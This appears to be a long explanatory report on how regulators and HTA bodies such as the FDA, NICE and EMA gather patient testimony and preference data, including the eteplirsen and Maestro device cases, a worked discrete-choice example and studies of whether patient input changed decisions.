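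Groups funded by the drug's maker also commented on 70 draft recommendations about whether to fund cancer drugs. They disagreed with 17 of the 19 that proposed refusing funding, and agreed at least in part with 48 of the 51 that proposed providing it. Too few groups without the maker's money commented for Lexchin to tell whether they would have reacted differently.

### Who speaks at FDA meetings

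Researchers have studied individual speakers at FDA meetings as well as organisations. In November 2025 Leah Rand and colleagues published an analysis in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 161 advisory committee meetings from 2015 to 2023, all of which included a vote on a new drug or a new use for an existing one. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* (2025) reports that 1,217 people gave 1,481 testimonies at the 155 meetings with public speakers. Eighty-two per cent supported approval, 11 per cent opposed it and 7 per cent were neutral.

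Patients and their families made up 48 per cent of the speakers. Among those with experience of the drug, 99 per cent wanted the FDA to approve it. Trial participants as a whole would probably be less unanimous, since some presumably had side effects or no benefit. In the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug-approval hearings* (2025), Rand said this raised the question of whether people with bad experiences were missing from the meetings. The study could not establish why they might be missing.

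Forty-three per cent of speakers disclosed a conflict of interest, and they were 11 per cent more likely to recommend approval than those who did not. The true number of conflicts may be higher, because the FDA encourages disclosure but does not require it. Most of the conflicts that patients and families disclosed were about travel. A family that cannot afford a weekday trip to suburban Maryland may be unable to attend unless the company pays, and accepting a plane ticket is different from holding shares. But company-paid travel still affects who attends, because a company has little reason to buy a ticket for someone its drug harmed.

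Earlier research found a stronger association. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and reported odds ratios of 3.0 to 6.1 for favourable testimony from speakers with financial ties. The difference in the percentage of favourable speakers is smaller than these ratios might suggest, because most speakers are favourable anyway. If 80 per cent of speakers without ties support a drug, the odds of support are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 3 would raise them to 12 to 1, so 92 per cent of speakers with ties would support it.

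Neither the new study nor the review shows that testimony changed a decision. Committees and the FDA consider much other evidence, and Rand said her team could not link what a speaker said to what happened afterwards.

### The eteplirsen case

The FDA's 2016 approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is the standard example of patients' testimony supporting a drug when the trial evidence was weak. People with Duchenne, nearly all of them male, cannot make enough dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Most lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and many die in their twenties or thirties. Eteplirsen makes cells skip one section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can make a shortened form of the protein. It suits about 13 per cent of patients.

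Its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, relied mainly on a study of 12 boys. Eight took the drug and four took a placebo for 24 weeks, then all 12 took the drug. This comparison was too small and short to show whether eteplirsen helped them walk. Sarepta then compared the boys with untreated boys in Italian and Belgian records and found that the treated boys could walk further after three years. The FDA's reviewers distrusted this result, partly because the distance a boy covers in a six-minute walking test depends on effort and encouragement, and everyone knew who was taking the drug. After about three and a half years of treatment, the boys' dystrophin averaged roughly 0.9 per cent of the normal level.

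More than 50 people spoke in the public session of the committee meeting on 25 April 2016, nearly all in favour of approval. Boys from the study and their parents described abilities the boys had kept longer than expected. The committee voted 7–3, with three abstentions, that the comparison with untreated boys did not provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. The FDA can also grant accelerated approval based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, if the company studies the drug further. The committee voted 7–6 that the dystrophin results did not meet even this standard.

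Further biopsies from 12 boys in another study showed dystrophin rising from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal after 48 weeks. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, judged the increase sufficient and overruled her reviewers. Ellis Unger, the senior official who objected to relying on anecdotes, appealed, but the commissioner, Robert Califf, let her decision stand. The FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2016, officially on the basis of the dystrophin increase rather than testimony.

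Later studies did not settle whether the drug works, and by the end of 2025 no randomised trial had shown that eteplirsen preserves muscle function. The European Medicines Agency refused the drug in 2018. In 2021 Sarepta's researchers published a larger study in which 79 boys took eteplirsen and 30 with other mutations went untreated. Half of the untreated boys dropped out, and the researchers concluded that this group was unsuitable for comparison anyway because its mutations gave the disease a different course. They again used outside records for comparison and reported that walking declined more slowly in the treated boys. In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of two similar drugs, for patients with other mutations, had missed its main goal. This result counts against the approach, although the trial did not test eteplirsen itself.

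The drug's advocates reply that delay also does harm. A boy who stops walking while researchers run another trial will not walk again even if the drug later proves effective. Few boys have the right mutation, so a large trial was never likely, and parents were reluctant to accept years of placebo infusions for a child who was losing muscle. The drug seemed to have few serious side effects, and families were willing to accept the risk that it did nothing. They also argued that a walking test doesn't measure other abilities that matter to a boy, such as feeding himself.

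Much of this is persuasive. Families are well placed to say which abilities matter and how much uncertainty they would accept. But even an honest and observant parent cannot know how the same boy would have fared without the drug. The decision also affects insurers and taxpayers, who pay around $300,000 a year for a typical patient whether or not the drug works. And approval can make a later placebo trial harder to run, because few families would risk a placebo when they could get the drug.

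### What the safeguards cost

Disclosure is the mildest safeguard and requires little of the agency. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropic organisation, wants federal agencies to require structured declarations from everyone who speaks to their advisory committees. Committee members already face stricter checks. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 17 meetings of FDA committees that discuss opioids and found that conflict-of-interest reviews had kept members from taking part on 15 occasions. More forms would burden small groups most, as they already struggle with existing ones.

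Declarations can also be wrong. Lexchin's *Information About Canadian Patient Groups' Conflicts of Interest and Industry Funding* (2025) compared what 74 groups told Canada's drug agency with what they disclosed on their websites and with the payments five companies had published. Seventeen groups declared company funding to the agency but named no company sponsors on their websites. One arthritis group named ten sponsors on its website but declared none in four submissions. Depending on the source, the Eczema Society of Canada received 6, 11 or 61 per cent of its income from industry. Some of the differences arise because the sources cover different years and the agency asks only about companies with an interest in the drug under review. A committee member would still struggle to work out how much any group depended on a company.

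A stricter option is to limit funding. Until September 2017, Canada's cancer-drug review refused submissions from any group that had only one company as a funder or got more than half of its operating funds from a single company. Lexchin wants the rule restored. The rule would exclude the groups most open to pressure, but some of them represent people with rare diseases, for whom only one company may be developing a drug. Those patients could lose their only organised representation. Lexchin found no public data on whether the old rule had ever excluded a group.

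Governments could replace the companies' money with their own. *Patient involvement at NICE*, a commentary in the trade publication pharmaphorum, makes the fair point that it is hard to run a patient group without funding. Many Canadian groups turned to industry after the federal government cut its support in the 1990s. By contrast, when Lexchin wrote in 2019, the Dutch health ministry was spending more than €40 million a year on patient and consumer organisations, and nearly all such groups in Sweden received public funding. Both countries have relatively few groups to support. Public money also creates dependence, since a government that pays for drugs may not welcome a group that demands expensive ones. When Lexchin wrote, no one had studied whether Dutch and Swedish groups took different positions from groups that rely on industry.

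It would be simpler for the agency to pay witnesses' travel costs itself or let them testify by video. Either change would deal with industry-paid travel, the most common conflict of interest among patients at FDA meetings, without excluding anyone. But it wouldn't bring in people who had a bad experience with the drug, because they may not know about the meeting or may not want to relive what happened.

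Another option is to seek out opposing witnesses. According to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Open Public Hearing Changes Urged*, consumer groups and academics at an FDA listening session asked the agency to hear from people harmed by drugs, while patient groups wanted more attention for those who had taken them in trials. At present, most of the opposition comes from public health organisations that represent no particular disease. They gave 13 per cent of the testimonies that Rand's team studied, and 72 per cent of their speakers opposed approval. These organisations can explain a trial's weaknesses but can't describe the experience of leaving one because of side effects.

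To find patients who dropped out of a trial, the FDA would probably need help from the company or the doctors who ran it, since they know who left. The FDA would have to protect those patients' privacy, give them time in a crowded meeting, and avoid making opinion look evenly divided when it is not. If 95 of 100 trial participants were glad they took the drug, hearing from one satisfied patient and one dissatisfied patient would mislead the committee about the other 98.

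## Turning patients' experience and preferences into evidence

A few witnesses can tell a committee what a disease is like, but not how many other patients would agree with them. Finding that out requires asking many patients the same questions and counting the answers. The choice of questions matters as much as the number of people, because asking patients how they feel does not show what they would give up to feel better.

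### Four kinds of patient evidence

Testimony is one person's account, and it can reveal an effect that nobody thought to measure. The patient experts in NICE's vedolizumab appraisal explained why they wanted to put off surgery that might affect their fertility. Their evidence showed what the disease and its treatment can do to someone's life, but not how many patients felt the same way.

In a structured submission, a patient organisation fills in an agency's template. The submission draws on more people than testimony does, so it can indicate which problems come up repeatedly among members and what they most want from a treatment. The members are not a random sample of patients, so a committee can't use the submission to estimate how common a problem is among all patients.

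A patient-reported outcome is a patient's own report of her health, such as a pain score, without a clinician's interpretation. Researchers usually collect these reports with a standard questionnaire at set times during a trial. If the trial is randomised, they can use the reports to tell whether people felt or functioned better on the new treatment than on the alternative.

A preference study measures which risks people would accept for which benefits. FDA's *Patient Preference Information* (2016), guidance for device makers that the agency has since replaced, gives the example of a treatment that relieves pain but reduces physical function. Patient-reported outcomes would record both changes, but only a preference study would show whether patients thought the relief was worth the loss of function. The FDA expected such studies to be most useful when no treatment is clearly best for everyone,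 when the evidence is uncertain, or when patients disagree with each other or with their doctors.

These methods work best together. Researchers who haven't listened to patients first may run a large, careful survey that leaves out what patients care about most.

### How a discrete-choice experiment works

Most people would struggle to say how large a risk of death they would accept for a given benefit, but they can usually say which of two treatments they would rather have. A discrete-choice experiment therefore asks people to choose repeatedly between described options, and an analyst works out from their choices how much weight they gave each feature.

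The researchers begin by choosing the attributes, which are the features that differ between options, and the levels each attribute can take. *Guidance or Misdirection*, a study of people with heart failure, used four attributes to describe an implanted device: extra time with stable or improved functioning, a 0 to 15 per cent risk of death within 30 days, a 0 to 40 per cent risk of complications in hospital, and a remote adjustment feature. Researchers need to choose the range of levels carefully because the FDA generally does not accept conclusions about levels outside the range a study covered, according to *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

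Researchers then build the choice sets. Four attributes with four levels each make 256 possible devices and more than 32,000 possible pairs, so a statistician selects a small number of pairs in which the attributes vary independently. If the riskier device always offered more benefit, researchers could not separate the effects of risk and benefit. Many surveys also let people refuse treatment. In the heart-failure study, choosing "no device" meant three years with marked limits on activity, followed by two years with symptoms even at rest.

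Researchers often check that people are paying attention by including a pair of options in which one is better in every respect. *Guidance or Misdirection* mainly tested the effect of giving people feedback on their answers to such questions. This feedback could teach them the task or steer their later answers.

Then the researchers recruit people who resemble the product's likely users. For some conditions, they can take a respondent's word for the diagnosis. In FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2024), a webinar on draft guidance, an agency economist said that a more specific condition might call for a doctor's confirmation. RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on patient preference information for devices* (2026) reports that, under the final guidance, people who complete the survey on their own should first go through a tutorial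 and a quiz.

Finally, the analyst fits a statistical model. In its simplest form, the value V of an option is the weighted sum of its features:

V = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

The model turns the values of two options, A and B, into the probability that someone chooses A:

Probability of A = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Two options of equal value each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and the better option's chance rises as the gap in value widens. A computer searches for the weights, called the model's coefficients, that best fit the choices people made.

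Suppose a survey about implants for severe back pain produced the following coefficients. The numbers are invented.

| Feature | Invented coefficient |
|---|---|
| Each point of pain relief on a ten-point scale | +0.50 |
| Each percentage point of risk of serious infection | −0.25 |
| Each percentage point of risk of lasting nerve damage | −0.50 |

Implant A offers 4 points of relief, with a 2 per cent risk of infection and a 1 per cent risk of nerve damage. Its value is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. Implant B offers 2 points of relief, with the same risk of infection and no risk of nerve damage, so its value is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The model predicts that about 62 per cent of people would choose A.

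The maximum acceptable risk is the value of a benefit divided by the disvalue of one unit of risk. Four points of relief are worth 2.0, and each percentage point of infection risk subtracts 0.25, so the maximum acceptable risk of infection is 2.0 ÷ 0.25 = 8 percentage points. The model predicts that only half of the respondents would accept the implant at this "maximum acceptable" risk, because the benefit and the risk cancel out. By the same calculation, an implant with a 5 per cent risk of infection would have to provide at least (5 × 0.25) ÷ 0.50 = 2.5 points of relief to offset that risk.

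The 8-point limit for infection applies only if the implant carries no other risk. By the same method, the maximum acceptable risk of nerve damage is 4 points, but patients would not accept both maximums together, because the combined harm (−4.0) would outweigh the benefit (2.0). With a 1 per cent risk of nerve damage, the limit for infection falls to 6 points. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* addresses this problem, using a survey of 419 people about heart-failure devices that raised the risks of both early death and serious bleeding.

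The example also assumes that every percentage point of risk matters equally, though the first may worry people more than the eighth. The heart-failure survey analysis avoided this assumption by estimating a separate weight for each level of risk and joining the results with straight lines.

The weights can also help compare existing treatments. Holmes, Plumpton and colleagues (2018), in *Patient‐Focused Drug Development Methods for Benefit–Risk Assessments*, applied patients' weights to trial results for several epilepsy drugs, then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking based on the trial results alone.

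### The obesity survey and the Maestro device

The first such survey intended to inform an approval by the FDA's device centre was about weight-loss devices. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) describes the survey of 540 US adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30, the usual definition of obesity. The FDA sponsored the survey and ran it with RTI Health Solutions, a research business. They selected respondents from an online panel to cover the whole range of BMI. The attributes included how much weight was lost and for how long, the type of surgery, dietary restrictions, side effects and the risk of death.

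The researchers used the answers to build a tool that estimates the highest risk of death a patient would accept for a given weight loss, or the smallest weight loss for which she would accept a given risk. In their example, a "risk tolerant" patient would accept a 0.01 per cent risk of death to lose about 10 per cent of her body weight for five years. A press release, RTI International's *Patient preferences considered for the first time in FDA decision*, repeats the figure but attributes it to "a patient". This is misleading, because a more cautious patient would want to lose more weight before accepting the same risk.

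On 14 January 2015 the FDA approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, a surgical implant meant to make people feel full sooner. It sits under the skin of the chest and sends electrical pulses that block signals in the vagus nerve, which connects the stomach and the brain. The main trial supporting approval randomly assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham. It measured how much excess weight they lost, meaning weight above what they would weigh at a BMI of 25. The results come from the FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*.

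| Goal at 12 months | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the sham by at least 10 percentage points of excess weight | 24.4% lost against 15.9%, a difference of 8.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 13.9) | No |
| At least 55% of people lose 20% of excess weight | 52.5% | No |
| At least 45% of people lose 25% of excess weight | 38.3% | No |
| Under 15% have a serious adverse event due to the device, its implantation or the therapy | 3.7% | Yes |

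People with the device lost significantly more weight than those with the sham. The gap had grown to 13.5 points by 18 months, but by then the researchers had data for only 72 per cent of the device group and 55 per cent of the sham group. Changes in blood pressure, cholesterol and similar measures did not differ significantly between the groups.

It is harder to say how much the survey contributed to the approval. Citeline's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reported that the agency "relied in part" on it. At the 2024 webinar, the FDA said only that it had considered the survey when assessing benefits and risks. RTI International's press release claimed that the survey had "impacted" the approval, but RTI's *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* concedes that it is impossible to say how much weight the agency gave it. That concession is more credible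 because RTI had an incentive to advertise its influence. The FDA had other grounds for approval, including the good safety results and the shortage of alternatives to major surgery.

The survey left room for judgement. The average BMI in the trial was about 41, so excess weight made up about 39 per cent of body weight. On a rough calculation, people with the working device therefore lost about 9.5 per cent of their total weight, close to the 10 per cent in the survey's example. But people with the sham lost about 6 per cent, so the device accounted for a loss of only about 3 per cent. The example also assumed that the loss would last five years, whereas the trial had only 18 months of results. None of the 157 people who received the working device died, but a group of that size can't rule out a risk of death of nearly 2 per cent, let alone show that the risk is as low as 0.01 per cent.

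FDA's *Consideration of Benefit-Risk Approaches for Weight-Loss Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency opened for comment in 2019, lists the Maestro as no longer commercially distributed and gives no reason. Devices also fail for commercial reasons, so this doesn't show that the survey was wrong. The survey may have had a longer influence through its tool. According to Ho and colleagues, the FDA's device centre was using it to define how effective new weight-loss devices should be.

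### The FDA's current guidance

On 30 March 2026, the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance, which dealt mainly with the decision to let a new device onto the market. According to the notice announcing the new version, FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), the guidance now also covers the design of devices and trials, applications for devices similar to existing ones, and enforcement, such as deciding whether patients should keep access to a device that breaks FDA rules.

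Submitting preference data is still voluntary, and the guidance binds neither the agency nor companies. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found only minor changes from the 2024 draft. The guidance now notes that preference data may be useful when a trial's key outcomes are subjective, compares methods in a new appendix, and gives companies more advice on choosing attributes. The FDA wants those attributes to match the outcomes in the clinical trial and warns that a study that omits an important benefit or risk may carry little weight.

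The guidance includes two cases in which preference data had a practical use. In one, a company wanted to sell its dialysis machine for home use without a carer. It surveyed 142 patients with the threshold technique, in which researchers vary a risk until the respondent changes her choice. Enough patients accepted the added risk for the study to support FDA clearance. In the other, a survey of parents determined the main measure of effectiveness for a trial of a new ear-tube system for children. This survey's influence is easier to trace than the obesity survey's because it appears in the trial's design.

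The guidance lists only two cases in a decade, though it doesn't claim to list them all. Hogan Lovells says the FDA has a limited record of relying on patient preference data and advises companies to ask the agency whether a study would matter before paying for one. The 2016 guidance also called for device labels to describe any preference data that had supported an approval. Eight years later, when someone at the webinar asked for an example of such a label, the FDA's staff had none to offer.

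Preference data cannot replace proof that a device works. The FDA's 2016 guidance describes a hypothetical knee implant that performs poorly in the trial as a whole but helps the patients in the most pain. If a survey found that this benefit exceeded the minimum that patients would accept, the agency might approve the implant for that group alone. If the evidence did not meet the legal standard for at least one identifiable group, the agency would refuse approval regardless of patients' preferences.

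The FDA has not yet issued equivalent final guidance for drugs. In February 2026 it published a draft, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, developed by an international body that harmonises the rules for medicines. Once final, it will cover the use of preference studies from a drug's early development to decisions after approval.

### Preference studies in health technology assessment

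HTA bodies use preference studies less than regulators do, mainly because these studies cover only part of what HTA bodies have to decide. A survey can show whether patients would accept a treatment's risks in return for its benefits, but an HTA body also has to consider what other patients would lose if the health system paid for it. In the invented example, patients would accept up to 8 percentage points of infection risk for 4 points of pain relief. NICE could not tell from that whether the implant was worth £10,000, or how much care people with asthma should give up to pay for it.

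The results are also hard to convert into QALYs, which NICE uses to compare treatments as different as a back implant and a cancer drug on one scale. The coefficients from a discrete-choice experiment have meaning only in relation to others from the same study, so a weight of 0.50 in one survey may not equal 0.50 in another. Researchers can link the results to QALYs by including length of life among the attributes, but a survey designed for a regulator may not include it. The FDA also advises companies to leave cost out of studies meant to inform its decisions, because cost is irrelevant to those decisions.

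HTA bodies must also decide whose preferences to use. In NICE's standard method, patients describe their own health on a questionnaire, and a sample of the public supplies the values that turn those descriptions into QALYs. The usual justification is that the public pays for the health service. A preference study supplies patients' values instead. An analyst who simply added them to the economic model might count the same pain relief twice.

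The argument for using preference studies anyway is that a QALY can miss things patients value, such as taking a tablet at home instead of travelling for an infusion. If a patient expert tells the committee that this matters to her, a survey could establish whether most patients agree. The committee could then consider the result in its discussion without changing the QALY calculation.

### What the surveys can get wrong

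People answering a survey don't have to undergo the operation, so they may accept a risk that would frighten them in a surgeon's office, or refuse one they would take if they were in more pain. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying the choices patients have actually made, but those choices also reflect what patients can afford, and there are none to study for a device that nobody can buy yet.

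Small probabilities are especially hard to convey in surveys. The FDA recommended showing risks in several forms at once, such as a percentage, a frequency and a grid of 100 small figures with some coloured in. A grid of 100 can show a 2 per cent risk, but showing the 0.01 per cent risk of death in the obesity survey's example would take 10,000 figures. Many respondents may have read 0.01 per cent as "very small" and given much the same answer for a risk ten times higher. Surveys about rare but severe risks from AI would face the same difficulty.

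Wording affects people's choices even when the numbers are easy to understand. In a 1982 experiment that the FDA cites, people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More of them chose surgery when told that 90 per cent of patients survived it than when told that 10 per cent died. The agency therefore advises researchers to present risks both ways and to test the wording before the survey begins.

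An average can also hide groups of patients who want different things. Suppose that in the back-pain example half the patients had a coefficient of −0.10 for infection risk and the other half −0.40. The average would still be −0.25, which gives a maximum acceptable risk of 8 points, but the first group would accept 20 points and the second only 5. A regulator who relied on the average might refuse an implant that the first group wanted, or approve one without telling the second group that they should avoid it. Analysts can look for such groups if the sample is large enough. In the home-dialysis study, only some patients preferred to treat themselves alone, and this was enough because nobody else had to.

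The FDA says that it now receives more industry-sponsored preference studies. A company that funds a study can choose the attributes, the wording and the participants, although its funding, like donations to patient groups, does not prove that the results are biased. Because submission is voluntary, the company can also withhold an unfavourable result. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the design with its staff before they start, which may prevent the worst omissions.

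Other people can run these studies too. A team from a university and a veterans' hospital ran a discrete-choice experiment on ways of attaching artificial legs to inform the FDA's decisions (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025, *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*). An agency can also commission its own survey, as the FDA did for obesity, but then it has to fund the work and decide which diseases to study first.

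## Checking whether patient input changed the decision

A committee that recommends a drug after hearing from patients might have recommended it anyway, and the FDA might have approved the Maestro implant without a patient survey. No agency runs the same review twice, so researchers have studied the question indirectly. They compare decisions made with and without patient input, trace patients' points through the published documents, ask the people who took part, or collect cases in which someone believes patients changed something. All four methods miss some kinds of influence, and with most of them researchers can also mistake politeness for influence.

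### Comparing decisions with and without input

The most obvious check is whether agencies approve drugs more often when patient groups have made submissions. Chang and colleagues made this comparison in 2015 for rare-disease drugs at NICE and the Scottish Medicines Consortium. *How are patient inputs considered in HTA?* (Gentilini and Rana, 2024) reports that Chang's team found no statistically significant association between submissions and positive decisions. Hamilton and colleagues made a similar comparison in Scotland a year later. Both teams conceded that this approach was likely to overlook other factors that affect decisions.

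Submissions could still make a difference despite the null result, because patient groups choose which drugs to write in about. They may work hardest on drugs that look likely to fail. These drugs would start at a disadvantage, so the groups could help several of them win approval without pushing their approval rate above that of other drugs. If groups instead write in mostly about drugs that doctors are already excited about, the comparison would overstate the effect of submissions.

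NICE also approves so many drugs that an effect of patient input would be hard to detect in its approval rate. NICE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts the share it recommends at 91 per cent. Suppose the rate was 91 per cent without patient input and 96 per cent with it, so that patients prevented more than half of all refusals. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a researcher would need about 380 appraisals of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. NICE invites patient organisations to every drug appraisal, so it would be hard to find 380 that went ahead without them.

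The effect of patient input is even harder to check for ultra-rare diseases, which affect up to about one person in 50,000. NICE appraises some drugs for these diseases in a separate programme for highly specialised technologies. Gentilini and Rana studied all 15 appraisals that the programme completed between January 2022 and August 2024. NICE approved 14 of the drugs, and patients or their organisations contributed to all 15 appraisals, so the outcomes were almost all the same and there were no appraisals without patient input to compare them with. All 14 approved drugs also came with a confidential discount. These discounts may have persuaded a doubtful committee, and outsiders can't see how large they were.

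In the United States, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the FDA's decisions with its advisory committees' recommendations, using 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22 per cent of cases. It was stricter than the committee in three quarters of these and more lenient in the rest. Disagreement was not associated with what public speakers had said or with media coverage.

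This finding counts against the idea that speakers at hearings routinely push the FDA to overrule its advisers, as many people believe happened with eteplirsen. But it doesn't show that the speakers had no effect. If their testimony swayed the committee and the agency equally, the two would still agree, and the data would not show the influence.

### Tracing patients' points through the documents

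Gentilini and Rana instead read the first written submissions from patient organisations and patient experts in 15 appraisals, and coded each statement by theme, such as the burden on carers or the side effects of treatment. They then searched NICE's final document on each drug for places where the committee explicitly attributed a point to patients. As a check, one of them recoded a random 30 per cent of the appraisals without seeing the first set of codes.

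They found 644 statements. Just over half were about living with the disease, 37 per cent about the treatment, and 10 per cent about the evidence. Patients complained, for example, that the outcome measures in some trials did not capture what mattered to them. Only eight statements were about the economic evidence, although cost-effectiveness is central to NICE's decisions.

On average, the final document credited patients with 48 per cent of the themes in their submissions. The share ranged from 9 to 73 per cent and did not vary with the decision.

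| Drug | Condition | Patients' themes credited in the final document | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eladocagene exuparvovec | AADC deficiency, which impairs movement from early childhood | 73% | Approved |
| Elosulfase alfa | Mucopolysaccharidosis type 4A, an inherited metabolic disease | 53% | Approved |
| Afamelanotide | Erythropoietic protoporphyria, which makes sunlight painful | 29% | Refused |
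| Onasemnogene abeparvovec | Spinal muscular atrophy, before symptoms appear | 9% | Approved |

Patients who wanted onasemnogene abeparvovec got the decision they hoped for, although the document showed hardly any sign that the committee had read their submissions. Patients with protoporphyria did not get the drug they wanted, even though the committee acknowledged their input three times as much.

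The committee was most likely to credit patients on daily life, social life and education, which appeared in all but one of the final documents. None of the documents credited what patients wrote about a treatment's effect on their mental health, which came up in nine submissions, or about its cost to families, which came up in seven. This is a poor result for NICE, because mental health and cost to families were among the few subjects on which patients tended to offer something nobody else had mentioned.

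Manufacturers had also raised 82 per cent of the patients' themes, and doctors and professional bodies had raised 45 per cent. If a committee heard the same point from the company and from patients, readers can't tell from its final document which of them persuaded it. But these figures may overstate the overlap, because Gentilini and Rana searched the other submissions for keywords such as "school". A sentence about missed schooling in a long company dossier could therefore count as a match for a parent's detailed account. They warn that the overlap may simply reflect the breadth of the companies' submissions.

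Patient groups also had financial ties to manufacturers. Gentilini and Rana report declared ties in eight of the 15 appraisals, although the payments they list come from nine. In five of the other six, NICE's form asked about links with the tobacco industry instead of drug companies. In the sixth, no patient organisation made a submission. Their list therefore includes a payment from every appraisal in which NICE asked patient organisations about links with drug companies.

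The declared payments ranged from £5,000 to £74,113. Novartis made the largest, to Spinal Muscular Atrophy UK, which took part in the appraisal that had the lowest share of credited themes. One case proves little, but this one doesn't suggest that payments led to more attention for patient input.

The basic weakness of this method is that a committee can mention patient input without being influenced by it. Hashem, Calnan and Brown (2017), in *Decision making in NICE single technological appraisals*, followed three drugs through NICE between 2012 and 2014 and observed nine committee meetings, including the sessions closed to the public. In one closed session, the chair said that the drug was not innovative but felt the need to mention that a charity considered it "ground breaking", so that nobody could accuse the committee of not taking patients seriously. Anyone who later traced the charity's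 point into the published guidance would have counted it as a case of patient influence.

The method also misses some influence. Patients may persuade a committee at the meeting with a point that was not in their submission. In Gentilini and Rana's sample, patients commented on the clinical evidence in five of the first submissions, but nine of the final documents referred to such comments. A committee may also adopt a patient's point without saying where it came from. A group that gets an outcome included in the scope has affected the appraisal before anyone writes a submission.

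In *What Is the Impact of Patient Voice on NICE Recommendations*, a conference abstract from November 2025, Jalan, Shan and Owens-Smith of the consultancy Red Nucleus tried to distinguish patient input that influenced a decision from input that was only mentioned. They reviewed 30 NICE appraisals from 2024 and 2025, excluding cancer drugs, and graded the impact of patient input on each. They rated the impact high in about 30 per cent of cases, where the final guidance noted the input and it helped to shape the recommendation. It was moderate in about 40 per cent, where the guidance referred to the input but it was not central, and low or unclear in about 25 per cent.

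These grades should be read with caution. The abstract defines both high and moderate impact as requiring a reference in the final guidance. About 70 per cent of cases received one of these two grades, yet the abstract also reports that only about 60 per cent of the guidance documents cited patients' insights. To grade a case as high impact, the reviewers also had to judge whether a point helped to shape the recommendation, using documents that NICE wrote to justify its decision.

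People inside an agency can consult better records. *Does Patient Input Add Value To Healthcare Decision-Making?* (Tan and Pearce, 2025) compared patients' testimonies with assessment reports, published guidance and committee minutes from the first two years of patient involvement at the Agency for Care Effectiveness, Singapore's HTA body. The agency received 112 responses for 11 assessments in the first year and 243 for 16 in the second. The paper concludes that the responses addressed uncertainties in the evidence and showed the committees which outcomes mattered to patients. It doesn't report how many funding recommendations changed, so the published figures don't show whether patients' influence grew along with their participation.

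### Asking the people who took part

Committee members know things that documents don't record, such as which remark made them reconsider. But they also have reasons to exaggerate the influence of patient input. Gentilini and Rana note that people tend to overstate their support for socially approved causes, and that committee members, as insiders, may be reluctant to call patient input tokenistic.

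Between 2015 and 2019, NICE asked its own committees whether patient input had made a difference to their decisions. It received 87 completed questionnaires about ten drugs for ultra-rare diseases, and no respondent said that patient input had made no difference. The results were very different for 26 surgical and similar procedures, for which it received 440 questionnaires from committee members and NICE staff. The published account gives the share who saw no impact as 60 per cent in one place and 35 per cent in another. Only 7 per cent said that the input had changed the recommendation.

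The contrast makes the favourable answers about drugs more believable, since respondents were evidently willing to say when patient input had achieved nothing. Differences in the available evidence plausibly explain the contrast. Patients with ultra-rare diseases wrote statements and came to the meeting, and there was little published research to weigh against what they said. For procedures, NICE mostly relied on short questionnaires from patients, about ten per procedure on average, and some committee members weren't sure that those patients had undergone the procedure in question.

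The European Medicines Agency has counted how often patients' comments changed its advice at an earlier stage, when companies ask how to design their trials. The agency invites one or two patients to comment on some of these plans. *The Added Value of Patient Engagement in Early Dialogue at EMA* (Murphy, Bere and colleagues, 2022) analysed 371 survey responses from the staff who coordinated the advice between 2017 and 2020. Patients' comments led to further reflection in 52 per cent of cases and changed the agency's advice in 20 per cent.

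"Further reflection" is weak evidence of influence, since a committee can reflect on a comment and then ignore it. The 20 per cent figure is more informative, but it should be compared with the share of cases in which patients wanted something different from the company's plan. Murphy and colleagues report that patients had agreed with the plan in 90 per cent of the cases where the advice stayed the same. That leaves about 8 per cent of all cases in which patients did not agree and the advice did not change. By this rough estimate, the agency changed its advice in about seven in ten of the cases where a patient wanted something different (20 out of 28). This is a much better record than "one in five" suggests, although the figures come from staff rating their own agency's programme.

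Patients often rate the impact of their input lower. *Patient advocacy group involvement in health technology assessments* (Single, Cabrera and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients rated it as low in South Korea and New Zealand and average in Taiwan. For *Experiences of patient organizations’ involvement in medicine appraisal and reimbursement processes*, Tran Minh, Airaksinen and Lahti (2024) interviewed 14 representatives of patient organisations in Finland. Many did not know whether their submissions mattered, because the authorities gave no feedback on individual submissions. A few suspected that the whole process existed to keep patient organisations satisfied.

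Patients are poorly placed to judge, though, because they rarely see the decisive discussion. Some of the Finnish representatives had noticed that final recommendations on hospital medicines were less restrictive than the drafts, and thought their comments might be the reason. Comparing the two versions is a sensible check because it shows an outsider roughly what changed after patients commented. But doctors and companies may comment on the same draft, so patients can't be sure that their own comments caused the change.

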